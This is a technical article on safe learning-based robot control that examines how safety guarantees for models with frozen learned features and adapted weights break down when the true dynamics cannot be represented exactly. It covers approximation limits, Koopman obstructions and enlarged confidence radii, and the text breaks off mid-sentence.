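# Feature mismatch in learned dynamics: safety guarantees when the true system lies outside the learned feature space

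## Learned dynamics models, fixed features and safety guarantees

A robot that picks up a payload of unknown mass must learn how the payload changes its motion before it can move safely. Safe learning-based control, a branch of robotics and control theory, studies this problem. Its controllers refine a model of the robot from data during operation, with a proof that, with high probability, the robot will not hit an obstacle, exceed a speed limit or break any other constraint its designers set. Many of these controllers predict motion with a weighted sum of features, which are functions of the robot's state and control input that a neural network learned in advance from related systems. During operation, the controller adjusts the weights and keeps the features fixed. The safety proof assumes that some choice of weights reproduces the true motion exactly, and feature mismatch means that no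 such choice exists.

The payload is a common example in the field, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses it to illustrate why robots so often face dynamics that their designers only partly know. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a real quadrotor with 35% extra payload tracked its path better with an adapting model than with a non-adaptive one. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) studied a free-flyer, a robot that glides in a plane on small thrusters and stands in for a cargo-moving spacecraft. In simulation, the robot and payload together weigh from 25 to 60 kg, and each axis is limited to 0.15 newtons of thrust and a speed of 0.2 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes about 3.3 metres at 25 kg and 8 metres at 60 kg, so a planner that uses the wrong mass can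 miss its stopping point by several metres.

### The model: a known part, an unknown part and noise

A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state of a system from its present state and the control input. For the free-flyer, the state $x$ holds position, heading and velocities, and the input $u$ holds two forces and a torque. Lew and colleagues write the true system as

$$x^{+} = h(x,u) + g(x,u,\xi) + \epsilon .$$

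Here $x^{+}$ is the next state, and $h$ is the part the designers know, such as the equations of motion for a standard 35 kg robot with its centre of mass in the middle. The unknown part $g$ is the error in $h$. It depends on hidden parameters $\xi$ (mass, rotational inertia, centre of mass) that differ between payloads but stay constant while the robot carries the same one. $\epsilon$ is a random disturbance of bounded size, drawn anew at each step.

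The learner models each component of $g$ as a weighted sum of $d$ features:

$$\hat g(x,u) = \theta^\top \phi(x,u) = \theta_1\phi_1(x,u) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(x,u).$$

The feature map $\phi$ turns a state and an input into $d$ numbers, and the vector $\theta$ holds the weights. (Each component of the state has its own weights and features; the formulas here leave out the index.)

In the simplest payload problem, only the mass $m$ is unknown, and one feature is enough. If the thrusters push with force $F$ for three seconds, the known model predicts a gain in speed of $3F/35$, while the true gain is $3F/m$. The true gain minus the predicted gain is $F$ times the constant $3(1/m - 1/35)$, so adding a term with $F$ as the feature and that constant as the weight makes the model exact for every possible mass. An off-centre payload is harder to model because pushing the robot also turns it, and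 turning also shifts it. Designers who do not want to work out suitable features by hand use a neural network to learn them.

### Learning the features offline, updating the weights online

*Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression* (Harrison, Sharma and Pavone, 2018) introduced ALPaCA, the training method used in much of this work. ALPaCA is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model on many related systems so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The training data are trajectories from systems with different hidden parameters, often generated by a simulator that draws a new mass and inertia each time.

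In each training step, the algorithm picks one system's trajectory and cuts it at a random point. It fits the weights to the data before the cut, predicts the observations after it, and scores the prediction by the probability it gave to the actual observations. Predictions score poorly if they are confident but wrong, or more uncertain than necessary. Gradient descent then improves the score by adjusting the network that computes the features, the average weights $\bar\theta_0$, and a matrix $\Lambda_0$ that records how tightly the weights of different systems cluster around that average. Together, $\bar\theta_0$ and $\Lambda_0$ form a prior, a probability distribution over weights before the robot has seen any data of its own.

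Including the fit in the training loop matters. Harrison and colleagues compared ALPaCA with a network trained on the same family of sine waves, of varying amplitude and phase, but without the fit in the loop. The uncertainty in both models' predictions shrank as data came in. ALPaCA had a good estimate of nearly the whole curve after a single point, while the other network's predictions were wrong.

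After training, the network is frozen. On the robot, the controller performs last-layer adaptation, meaning that it updates only $\theta$. The method is Bayesian linear regression, which combines the prior with the data under an assumption of Gaussian noise. After $t$ observations the estimate $\bar\theta_t$ and its precision matrix $\Lambda_t$ are

$$\Lambda_t = \Phi^\top\Phi + \Lambda_0, \qquad \bar\theta_t = \Lambda_t^{-1}\left(\Phi^\top G + \Lambda_0\bar\theta_0\right).$$

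Each row of $\Phi$ holds the feature values at one observation, and the matching row of $G$ holds the residual, which is the observed next state minus the prediction of $h$. The term $\Phi^\top\Phi$ measures excitation, or how well the data cover the different directions of feature space. Precision becomes high in directions the robot has exercised often and stays at its prior value in directions it has never exercised. In the equation for the weights, $\Phi^\top G$ carries the information from the data and $\Lambda_0\bar\theta_0$ carries the training average. Multiplying their sum by $\Lambda_t^{-1}$ gives a precision-weighted average, so the prior dominates at first and the data dominate later.

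The model's variance for the next observation is $\sigma^2(1 + \phi^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This variance depends on where the robot has been but not on the residuals $G$, so the stated uncertainty shrinks at the same rate whether the features are right or wrong.

### The form of a safety guarantee

To turn an estimate into a safe plan, the controller needs to know how wrong the estimate could be. A confidence set is a set of weights, computed from data, that should contain the true weights with a stated probability. In this setting it is an ellipsoid around the current estimate,

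$$\mathcal C_t = \{\theta : (\theta-\bar\theta_t)^\top\Lambda_t(\theta-\bar\theta_t) \le \beta_t^2\},$$

narrow in the directions that the data cover well and wide in the others. A theorem supplies the scaling factor $\beta_t$.

The planner uses the confidence set to compute reachable sets. For a proposed sequence of inputs, the reachable set at step $k$ contains every state the robot could be in for some weight vector in $\mathcal C_t$ and some allowed disturbances. Together, the sets for all steps form a tube. Lew and colleagues hold the weights constant along each predicted trajectory because a payload's mass does not change between steps. The planner accepts a sequence of inputs only if the whole tube avoids the obstacles and stays within the limits.

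The robot also needs a robust invariant set to retreat to. This is a region that a known backup controller can keep the system in under any allowed disturbance and, here, with any payload. Lew and colleagues assume the robot starts in such a set, for instance hovering near a fixed point under a simple feedback law. If the tube that leads to the goal is too wide, the robot makes a short exploratory movement, returns to the set and plans again with the new data.

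The resulting guarantee has the form

$$\mathbb P\left(x_t \in \mathcal X_{\text{free}} \text{ and } u_t \in \mathcal U \text{ for all } t\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal X_{\text{free}}$ is the set of safe states, $\mathcal U$ the set of permitted inputs and $\delta$ the failure probability that the designers allow. With $\delta = 0.1$, at most one deployment in ten may include a violation of any kind at any time. Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, define safety the same way for a related controller.

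The joint guarantee is stronger than a per-step guarantee because it covers the entire run, however long it lasts. Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims into three levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a set probability, and constraints that the controller only encourages. They define the probabilistic level separately for each constraint at each time step. A robot that is safe with probability 99% at each of 100 steps, with independent failures, has only a 37% chance of staying safe throughout. The joint guarantee instead rests on the probability of a single event, that the true weights lie in every confidence set the controller computes. Whenever this event occurs, the true trajectory lies inside the tube. If the true system lies outside the feature space, it has no true weights, so the event is undefined and the proof doesn't apply.

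### Noise, estimation error and representation error

A prediction can be wrong for three reasons, which a small example can separate. Suppose the unknown part of the dynamics is the speed that a cart loses to drag in one time step, and the true loss is $0.8v^2$ for speeds $v$ between 0 and 1 metre per second. The learner has two features, the constant 1 and the speed $v$, so it can only fit straight lines. The line with the smallest worst-case error is $0.8v - 0.1$. It is off by 0.1 at $v=0$, $v=0.5$ and $v=1$, and by less at every other speed in this range.

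Now suppose that after a few observations the learner's line predicts a loss of 0.34 at $v = 0.5$, and the cart then loses 0.22. The prediction was 0.12 too high. The parts are these:

| Source | Calculation at $v=0.5$ | Share of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | measured 0.22, true 0.20 | +0.02 |
| Representation error | true 0.20, best line 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Estimation error | best line 0.30, learner's line 0.34 | −0.04 |

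Estimation error comes from noisy and limited data, and it can shrink as informative data accumulate. Noise will disturb the next step regardless of the amount of data, but it averages out over many steps, and the controller already allows for its full range. Representation error is systematic, and no amount of data removes it while the features stay fixed. For example, a straight line cannot match a curve, however many data points are used to fit it.

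In general, for one system, the representation error is

$$\Delta = \min_\theta \max_{x,u} \left| g(x,u) - \theta^\top\phi(x,u) \right| ,$$

the largest gap, over all allowed states and inputs, between the true dynamics and the best weighted sum of the features. Feature mismatch means $\Delta > 0$. For the cart, $\Delta = 0.1$. A guarantee that covers a whole family of payloads needs a bound on $\Delta$ that holds for every member of the family.

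$\Delta$ describes the best available weights, which regression may not find. With unlimited data spread evenly over all speeds, least squares converges to the line $0.8v - 0.133$, which is off by 0.133 at both ends of the range. With unlimited data from speeds below 0.5 only, it converges to $0.4v - 0.033$ and predicts a loss of 0.37 at full speed, where the true loss is 0.8. The stated variance still falls to the noise level. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the evenly trained model predicts a loss of 0.267 ± 0.04 (two standard deviations) at $v=0.5$. The true value of 0.20 lies outside that interval, and more data will not change this.

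Researchers working on Koopman methods, a neighbouring field, distinguish the same two errors. These methods describe a nonlinear system through the linear evolution of a finite "dictionary" of functions, which plays the role of the features. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025) separates the projection error, which comes from the finite dictionary, from the learning error, which comes mainly from regression on finite data. The bound in *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (2026) adds the two. Its learning term shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, down to a remainder set by the sampling time, while its projection term does not depend on the amount of data. The paper assumes a bound on the projection error and carries that bound through the analysis instead of setting the error to zero.

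### The two assumptions on the learned model

Lew and colleagues do set it to zero. Besides the safe starting region, their proof makes two assumptions about the result of offline training.

The capacity assumption is that the features can express every system that may occur. In symbols, for every $\xi$ there is a weight vector $\theta^*(\xi)$ such that

$$\theta^*(\xi)^\top\phi(x,u) = g(x,u,\xi) \quad \text{for all } x\in\mathcal X,\ u\in\mathcal U .$$

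This is a case of what learning theorists call realizability, where the true system is one of the models the learner can express, so $\Delta = 0$. In an appendix, Lew and colleagues write the condition with a general error bound and then set the bound to zero. They call this standard in the literature and reasonable in practice, and leave the extension of their safety theorem to future work.

The calibration assumption is that the prior over weights is wide enough. In symbols,

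$$\mathbb P\left( (\theta^*(\xi)-\bar\theta_0)^\top\Lambda_0(\theta^*(\xi)-\bar\theta_0) \le \sigma^2\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i) \right) \ge 1-\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\delta}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of state components and $\chi^2_d(p)$ is the value that the sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables stays below with probability $p$. The left side measures how far a system's true weights lie from the training average. For a randomly drawn payload, that distance must fall within the range the prior allows at least as often as the prior implies. The factor of two in $\delta_i$ splits the risk budget between a bad prior and bad luck with the noise.

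Capacity is a much stricter condition than calibration. Calibration may fail for a small share of systems, and designers can fix a prior that is too narrow by widening it. Capacity must hold for every payload at every state and input, and widening the prior does not help satisfy it. Calibration also depends on capacity, since its formula uses $\theta^*(\xi)$, which exists only if the features are exact. Lew and colleagues argue that designers can check both conditions before deployment by measuring predictive performance on validation data.

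### Why designers accept exact features

Fixed features are appealing partly because the weights enter the model linearly, so fitting them is a least-squares problem with a single solution and a well-understood error. Other methods adapt a whole network by gradient descent, and Lew and colleagues note that the non-convex objective makes guarantees hard to derive.

A small $d$ also keeps the confidence sets usable. The free-flyer model has six state components and 32 features for each. With $\delta = 0.1$, the quantile $\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)$ in the calibration assumption is about 54. With 128 features it would be about 169, and the prior ellipsoid's radius, measured in the units that $\Lambda_0$ sets, would grow by three quarters. Wider sets make wider tubes, and a tube that is too wide leaves no safe plan to the goal. Sinha and colleagues note that a large enough number of random features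 can approximate any function, but that the confidence intervals scale poorly with the number of features. Gaussian processes, which are flexible and usually have infinitely many features, have the same problem. According to Lew and colleagues, the theoretical scaling factor $\beta$ for such models is often too large for practical use, and experimenters replace it with a smaller one, which gives up the guarantee.

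Harrison and colleagues also speed up the update by using a recursive form, whose computation time per observation grows with $d^2$ instead of $d^3$ and does not depend on the number of earlier observations. The computation time of standard Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of observations, which is a serious drawback for a robot that collects several each second.

Harrison and colleagues list lower capacity than fully adaptive networks among ALPaCA's limitations. They built a test function that jumps between two values at random places because fixed features struggle to capture such jumps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that features learned in one environment may miss the effects of another. They propose meta-learning across many environments to address this, and on that basis they leave misspecified features out of their analysis.

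The design remains in use. In *ARCADE*, Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025) use a frozen network and Bayesian regression on the last layer to fly a quadrotor with a swinging payload that it drops in mid-flight. They ask whether adapting the linear layer alone is expressive enough to capture the true dynamics, and answer with a lemma that the estimated weights converge to the true weights $\theta^*$ if the data excite every direction of feature space. But the lemma assumes that $\theta^*$ exists, so it does not establish whether a frozen network's features admit such weights for a real robot.

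## Whether a fixed set of features can contain the true dynamics

True weights $\theta^*$ exist for a system exactly when its unknown part $g$ is a weighted sum of the $d$ features. These weighted sums form a space of functions with at most $d$ dimensions. One feature is enough for a single system, because that feature could be $g$ itself. But the same features have to work for a whole family of systems, one for each value of the hidden parameters $\xi$. They can represent the family exactly only if the functions $g(\cdot,\xi)$ together span at most $d$ dimensions. If the family has $d+1$ linearly independent members (none of them a weighted sum of the others), every set of $d$ features misses at least one, however the features are trained.

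### An unknown mass, frequency or location

An unknown mass passes this test, as in the payload example, because $1/m$ enters only through the weight on the force. Parameters may enter a model in complicated ways and still cause no trouble if they separate from the state and input like this. A wave with unknown amplitude $A$ and phase $c$ needs two features, since

$$A\sin(4x+c) = (A\cos c)\sin 4x + (A\sin c)\cos 4x .$$

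In one simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a car drives over hills. The controller is given each hill's start and end points but not its slope. Each hill has a feature that is nearly constant on the hill and nearly zero elsewhere, so only the weights depend on the slopes.

This separation is easy to lose. Suppose a robot's thrusters turn with its body, and a torque $\tau$ acts on an unknown inertia $J$, starting from rest. After $s$ seconds the body has turned by $\tau s^2/2J$, so in a three-second step the robot gains a speed of

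$$\frac{F}{m}\int_0^3 \cos\!\left(\frac{\tau s^2}{2J}\right) ds$$

along its original heading. At any instant, the accelerations are linear in $1/m$ and $1/J$. Over the whole step, $J$ ends up inside a cosine together with $\tau$, and no finite set of features is exact for all inertias. A model that predicts the next state can therefore need infinitely many features even if the equations of motion need only a few.

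The simplest example of this kind is a term $\sin(\omega x)$ with unknown $\omega$. Differentiating it twice multiplies it by $-\omega^2$, and functions that the same linear operation multiplies by different factors are linearly independent. Linear combinations of $d$ features therefore cannot exactly represent the terms for any $d+1$ distinct positive frequencies, on any interval. In practice, the error is small if $x$ and $\omega$ are suitably bounded. For $|x|\le 1$ and frequencies up to 4, linear combinations of the first five odd powers of $x$ approximate every such term to within about 0.1, and the first eight to within 0.00005.

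A discontinuity is much harder to approximate when its location is unknown. Let a contact force be 0 in front of a wall and 1 beyond it, with the wall anywhere between $x=0$ and $x=1$. Any two of these step functions differ by 1 between their walls. If $d$ features could approximate all of them with an error of at most $r<1/2$, the approximations for different walls would be at least $1-2r$ apart. But there are infinitely many wall positions, and a bounded part of a $d$-dimensional space cannot contain infinitely many points that are all at least a fixed distance apart. The worst-case error is therefore at least 1/2 for every $d$. The constant function 1/2 achieves this error with one feature, so adding more features does not reduce $\Delta$. The same is true of a gust with a sharp edge at an unknown location.

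### How fast the error falls as features are added

The Kolmogorov $d$-width of a family is the smallest worst-case error that any $d$-dimensional feature space can reach over it:

$$w_d = \inf_{\phi}\ \sup_{\xi}\ \inf_{\theta}\ \left\| g(\cdot,\xi)-\theta^\top\phi \right\| ,$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all maps with $d$ features. If the norm is the largest gap over all states and inputs, $w_d$ is the best bound on $\Delta$ that any designer could promise for the whole family.

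Most published rates come from model reduction, a field that compresses large physical simulations into small ones. For heat flow and similar problems with one unknown parameter, the width falls exponentially with $d$, as Hesthaven, Peherstorfer and Unger (2026) report in *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems*. For $p$ parameters, *On the Optimality of Reduced-Order Models for Band Structure Computations* (2026) gives the bound

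$$w_d \le C e^{-\beta d^{1/p}},$$

and links exponential decay to solutions that depend analytically (very smoothly) on the parameters. The root $1/p$ makes a large difference. The free-flyer has four hidden parameters, counting both coordinates of its centre of mass. If its dynamics followed this bound with $C=1$, lowering the bound from 0.1 to 0.01 would take $2^4=16$ times as many features, or 512 instead of 32.

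For moving jumps, Hesthaven and colleagues prove in *Reduced Basis Methods* (2015) that the root-mean-square error with $d$ features is at least $c/\sqrt d$. Dividing the interval into $2d$ equal parts and subtracting each step function from the next gives $2d$ pulses that do not overlap, each with a root-mean-square size of $1/\sqrt{2d}$. These pulses are orthogonal, so $d$ features can capture at most half of their total squared size, and at least one pulse keeps an error of $1/(2\sqrt d)$ or more. Since each pulse is the difference of two steps, at least one step has an error of $1/(4\sqrt d)$ or more. Reducing the root-mean-square error to 0.01 would therefore take at least 625 features.

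The rate depends on how one measures the error. *Transformed snapshot interpolation* (2015) gives upper and lower bounds showing that, with the average absolute error, the width for a moving jump falls like $1/d$. Extra features narrow the zone around the wall where the model is wrong, but they do not reduce the error inside that zone. A designer who tracks average validation error would see steady improvement as $d$ grows, even though $\Delta$ stays at half the contact force.

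Real contacts and gusts usually have edges of some width, and smoother edges are easier to approximate. *Depth separation for reduced deep networks in nonlinear model reduction* (2020) treats profiles that are continuous but have a jump in a higher derivative, and its lower bound on the error still falls only as a power of $d$. Even a smooth profile can require many dimensions if it is narrow. Hesthaven and colleagues move a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.015 across a unit interval and need at least 150 dimensions to reproduce the data to double precision, while a heat-flow example on a grid of the same size needs 20.

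### What universal approximation theorems promise

Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some sufficiently large network stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function everywhere in the region. The basic theorems do not guarantee zero error, give the required size in advance, or limit the error outside the region. Error outside the fitted region can be large. For example, the eight powers of $x$ that fit every wave to within 0.00005 on $|x|\le1$ miss by more than 4,000 at $x=3$ and $\omega=4$ with the same weights, although the wave never exceeds 1.

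The theorems also let the network depend on the function, but in last-layer adaptation, designers must fix the features before they know which system the robot will face. One feature map can still cover a whole family of systems if $g$ is jointly continuous in the state, the input and the hidden parameters, and all of these range over closed, bounded sets. Then every system in the family is within $\varepsilon$ of at least one of a finite number of systems, whose dynamics can be used as the features. So a finite $d$ exists for every tolerance, but it may be very large. This argument doesn't apply to the moving wall, because the force at a given point jumps as the wall passes it.

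### Hand-chosen, random, quadrature and meta-learned features

Hand-chosen features are the only kind here that can be exact by design, and they keep $d$ small. But designers must know the form of the physics to choose them, and often they don't. Sinha and colleagues give the example of vortices in an aircraft's wake.

Random Fourier features need less knowledge. They are cosines,

$$\phi_i(z)=\sqrt{2/d}\,\cos(a_i^\top z+b_i), \qquad z=(x,u),$$

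with frequencies $a_i$ and offsets $b_i$ drawn at random. With enough of them, the product $\phi(z)^\top\phi(z')$ approximates a kernel, a function that measures how similar the outputs at two points should be. Each kernel generates a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions, usually with infinitely many features, in which a norm measures how complex a function is. Agudelo-España, Nemmour and colleagues, in *Learning Random Feature Dynamics for Uncertainty Quantification*, use random features because the fitting time grows as $d^3+td^2$, which is much less than for an exact Gaussian process when observations far outnumber features. They take a confidence bound proved for the full kernel and apply it to the random features, and they caution that the resulting reachable sets hold only "in an approximate sense".

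A good approximation of the kernel does not guarantee a small $\Delta$. Takemori and Sato (2020), in *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits*, note that random features approximate the kernel, whereas their problem requires a small maximum error on the unknown function. They instead use a greedy algorithm. Each feature is the kernel centred at one point, and at each step the algorithm adds the point where the worst-case error is largest. The points depend on the kernel and not on the unknown function, so the same features work for every function whose RKHS norm is at most some number $B$.

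This does give a bound on $\Delta$. For a maximum error of $B\varepsilon$ with $r$ input variables, the number of features is of order

$$\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{r}\ \text{for infinitely smooth kernels}, \qquad \varepsilon^{-r/\nu}\ \text{for kernels of finite smoothness } \nu .$$

The free-flyer has six state variables and three inputs, so $r=9$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from $0.1$ to $0.01$ multiplies the first expression by 512 and the second, with $\nu=5/2$, by about 4,000. These upper bounds are too large to be of much use for a controller that must replan while it moves, though a particular robot may need far fewer features.

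Quadrature Fourier features use fixed frequencies from a numerical integration rule instead of random ones. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, use these features for safe learning because random features do not give reliable confidence bounds. The method works for few kernels. Of the three common ones Takemori and Sato discuss, only the squared exponential kernel qualifies when there is more than one input variable. Quadrature features only approximate the kernel, but Zhou and colleagues write the unknown dynamics as an exact weighted sum of them.

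Meta-learned feature sets can be much smaller because training fits them to the differences between the systems in the data. Sinha and colleagues use five features for a simulated quadrotor in a band of wind with unknown speed and direction. The wind's speed can be factored out as a weight, but its direction cannot, because each direction gives a ridge of force at a different angle. Ridges at different angles are linearly independent, so five features cannot represent them all exactly, and the exact-feature assumption in the paper's safety theorem fails for the wind in its simulation. Five features may well approximate the wind force closely, and the controller performed well, but the paper gives no bound on $\Delta$.

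A designer can respond by adding features, but this widens the confidence sets. With 512 features per state component, the radius of the free-flyer's prior ellipsoid would more than triple. For a fixed amount of data, adding features beyond some point widens the tube, even as $\Delta$ keeps shrinking.

### The obstruction for Koopman models

The features in a Koopman model must meet a stricter condition: $z=F(x)$ must satisfy $\dot z=Az$ for a fixed matrix $A$. This lets engineers use the well-developed tools for linear systems. *Koopman operator theory* (2026) includes an example with a variable that halves at each step. Its square falls to a quarter of its previous value and its cube to an eighth, so all three evolve linearly, and they supply every nonlinear term in the rest of the system. Few systems have features that work this way. For systems with control inputs, *On the Existence of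 Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) identifies three structural properties that are necessary and sufficient for an exact linear model.

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove an impossibility result for systems without inputs, $\dot x=f(x)$, whose solutions are unique and depend continuously on the starting state. The result concerns $\omega$-limit sets. The $\omega$-limit set of a trajectory contains the states that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to as time goes on, such as a resting point or a repeating cycle. The conditions are:

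- The region $\mathcal X$ is path-connected, and trajectories that start in it stay in it.
- Every trajectory in $\mathcal X$ is precompact, which means that its closure is a compact subset of $\mathcal X$. It neither runs off to infinity nor approaches a point missing from the region.
- $\mathcal X$ contains more than one $\omega$-limit set, but at most countably many.

Under these conditions, no continuous one-to-one $F$ turns the system into a finite-dimensional linear one. Any continuous $F$ that makes the evolution linear maps all the limit sets to the same set, so it takes the same value at every resting point. The proof uses the fact that in a linear system, the states that end up in a given limit set form a closed set. If $F$ mapped some limit sets to different sets, it would split the connected image of $\mathcal X$ into countably many disjoint closed sets, which a theorem of Sierpiński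 rules out.

For $x<1$, the system $\dot x=x^2-1$ has one resting point, at $-1$, and the feature $z=(x+1)/(x-1)$ satisfies $\dot z=-2z$ exactly. If the region also includes the second resting point, $x=1$, this feature is undefined there, and by the theorem no other continuous one-to-one map can replace it.

The result carries over to learned features in a limited form. Liu and colleagues show that, for any continuous $F$ that separates two limit sets, $F$ cannot fit the data with zero error if the sampling interval is short enough and enough samples are spread over the region. This does not rule out an $F$ that separates the limit sets and has a small error.

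The obstruction also does not apply to ordinary last-layer models. One of the paper's examples is the Duffing system, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction over two valleys. It has three resting points, so an exact, continuous, one-to-one Koopman model is impossible. But its acceleration, $-0.5x_2-x_1^3+x_1$, is an exact weighted sum of three features.

Earlier papers often claimed that several isolated resting points are enough to rule out a linear model. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, disprove this by constructing smooth systems that have any countable number of isolated resting points and still embed in a linear system. Some trajectories of these systems run off to infinity, so the precompactness condition fails. The countability condition also matters. A sphere rotating about its axis moves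 linearly and has two isolated resting points, the poles, but each circle of latitude is a separate limit set, so there are uncountably many.

Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where each trajectory is precompact in at least one time direction, provided that the limit sets in both directions are countable in total. The extension has a weaker conclusion, that the image of one limit set contains the images of all the others, so $F$ cannot fully separate them. Another obstruction that Arathoon and Kvalheim list may matter more for robots. A system with two or more asymptotically stable resting points, such as a robot that can settle either upright or on its side, has no smooth linear embedding.

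### Features in a new environment

Widths and representation errors are defined for a particular family of systems, and a robot may meet a system outside the family its designers trained for. In the wind simulation by Sinha and colleagues, the training winds blow at 3 to 5 metres per second, at up to 45 degrees to either side of the vertical. A new wind could fall outside this family by its speed or its direction. A wind of 7 metres per second from a familiar direction would have the same shape in space as the training winds, so the features would still suit it, although the prior over the weights may be too narrow. A wind from 80 degrees would have a shape that never occurred in training, and the five features may not be able to reproduce it with any weights.

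Sinha and colleagues suggest that future work could tighten the planner's constraints by an empirical bound on the feature error, obtained, for example, by bootstrapping (refitting on resampled data). This would be better than assuming zero error, but resampling the training winds cannot show how well the features will work in a wind absent from the data.

Singh and Mukherjee (2024), in *LeARN*, tested learned features outside their training range on recorded quadrotor flights. They trained on winds of up to 6.1 metres per second and compared the learned features with a library of sines and cosines chosen after extensive trials on the same dataset. As the test wind increased from 4.2 to 12.1 metres per second, the mean squared error for translational motion on held-out data rose by 45% with the learned features (from 0.208 to 0.302) and by 20% with the hand-picked ones (from 0.194 to 0.232).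 For rotation, both errors more than doubled, and the learned features did slightly better at both speeds. The comparison favours the sines and cosines because the quadrotor flew figure-eights, which are periodic. It also understates the problem for last-layer adaptation, because Singh and Mukherjee retrained their whole network in each new wind, while a controller with frozen features can change only the last-layer weights.

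## Confidence sets with exact and inexact features

Frozen features rarely fit a real robot exactly, so a designer needs to know how much a small $\Delta$ weakens the confidence set. The set's proof assumes exact features in one line. Adding an error term to that line and repeating the proof gives a larger radius that works for any known $\Delta$.

### The radius when the features are exact

Lew and colleagues prove that, under the capacity and calibration assumptions, the true weights of each state component lie in $\mathcal C_t$ at all times $t$ with probability at least $1-2\delta_i$, if the radius is

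$$\beta_t = \sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\delta_i} + \log\frac{\det\Lambda_t}{\det\Lambda_0}} \;+\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_t)}\,\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)} .$$

Since $\delta_i=\delta/2n$, the failure probabilities of all $n$ components add up to at most $\delta$.

The first square root is the noise term. Its determinant ratio measures how much information the robot has gathered, and it makes the radius grow slowly with the data. If $\Lambda_0$ is the identity matrix and feature vectors have length at most 1, the noise term for the free-flyer's 32 features and $\delta=0.1$ is at most $7.4\sigma$ after 100 observations and $13.9\sigma$ after 10,000. With Gaussian noise, a set that had to hold only at one time, with the time and inputs fixed in advance, would need about $7.3\sigma$ in both cases. The noise term here is larger because the guarantee holds at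 all times.

The second square root is the prior term, which accounts for the distance between this robot's weights and the training average. Its eigenvalue ratio is the prior's highest precision in any direction divided by the lowest precision after $t$ observations. The ratio can exceed 1, but a factor of 1 is always enough, because data never reduce the precision in any direction. Lew and colleagues found their sets most conservative early in learning, when the prior term dominates, so they added a penalty during offline training to lower a bound on this ratio.

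The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári about linear bandits, a class of problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes a noisy reward. It starts from the line

$$G = \Phi\theta^* + \epsilon ,$$

which writes the observed residuals as an exact weighted sum of the features plus noise. Substituting this into the formula for the estimate gives

$$\bar\theta_t-\theta^* = \Lambda_t^{-1}\Phi^\top\epsilon \;-\; \Lambda_t^{-1}\Lambda_0(\theta^*-\bar\theta_0).$$

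The noise term of $\beta_t$ bounds the part with $\epsilon$, and the prior term bounds the rest. The controller's inputs depend on the effects of earlier noise, so $\Phi$ and $\epsilon$ are not independent. The 2011 theorem allows for this dependence by assuming only that the noise at each step has mean zero and light tails, given everything that came before.

For a prediction at $z=(x,u)$, the set gives the bound

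$$\left|g(z)-\bar\theta_t^\top\phi(z)\right| \le \beta_t\, s_t(z), \qquad s_t(z)=\sqrt{\phi(z)^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi(z)} .$$

The factor $s_t(z)$ is small where the data cover the features well. If the data cover all 32 directions evenly in the example above, $s_t(z)$ falls from 0.49 after 100 observations to 0.056 after 10,000, and the bound on the prediction error falls from $5.4\sigma$ to $0.8\sigma$. The bound approaches zero as observations are added.

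### Adding an error to each observation

Now let the features be inexact, and let $\theta^\circ$ be the weights with the smallest worst-case gap. The data become

$$G = \Phi\theta^\circ + r + \epsilon ,$$

where each entry of $r$ is the gap at one observation and has size at most $\Delta$. The theorem for the noise does not cover $r$. At a given state and input, the gap is the same on every visit, so it does not average out.

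The estimate therefore has an additional error of $\Lambda_t^{-1}\Phi^\top r$. In an appendix, Lew and colleagues bound it in Corollary A.1, for a simpler prior with mean zero, precision $\lambda$ in every direction, and true weights of length at most $S$. The radius becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\delta}+\log\frac{\det\Lambda_t}{\det\Lambda_0}} \;+\; \sqrt{\lambda}\,S \;+\; D_t , \qquad D_t\le\Delta\sqrt t .$$

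The square root comes from the length of the vector $r$. Its $t$ entries each have size at most $\Delta$, so its length is at most $\Delta\sqrt t$. Regression projects $r$ onto the directions that the features can represent and shrinks it slightly towards the prior, and neither operation can lengthen it. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) proves the same bound for any sequence of feature vectors, however the learner chose them.

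Lew and colleagues call the extension of their main theorem to inexact features simple. For the confidence set, it is. The same steps give a radius of $\beta_t+\Delta\sqrt t$ with the learned prior, provided that the calibration assumption holds for $\theta^\circ$ in place of the true weights. But the larger set contains only $\theta^\circ$, and the robot does not move exactly as $\theta^\circ$ predicts. A bound on the true dynamics needs another $\Delta$:

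$$\left|g(z)-\bar\theta_t^\top\phi(z)\right| \le \left(\beta_t+\Delta\sqrt t\right)s_t(z)+\Delta .$$

A planner must therefore widen its tube twice, once for the larger set of weights and once for the gap at every step.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use a tighter allowance. They replace $\Delta\sqrt t\,s_t(z)$ with

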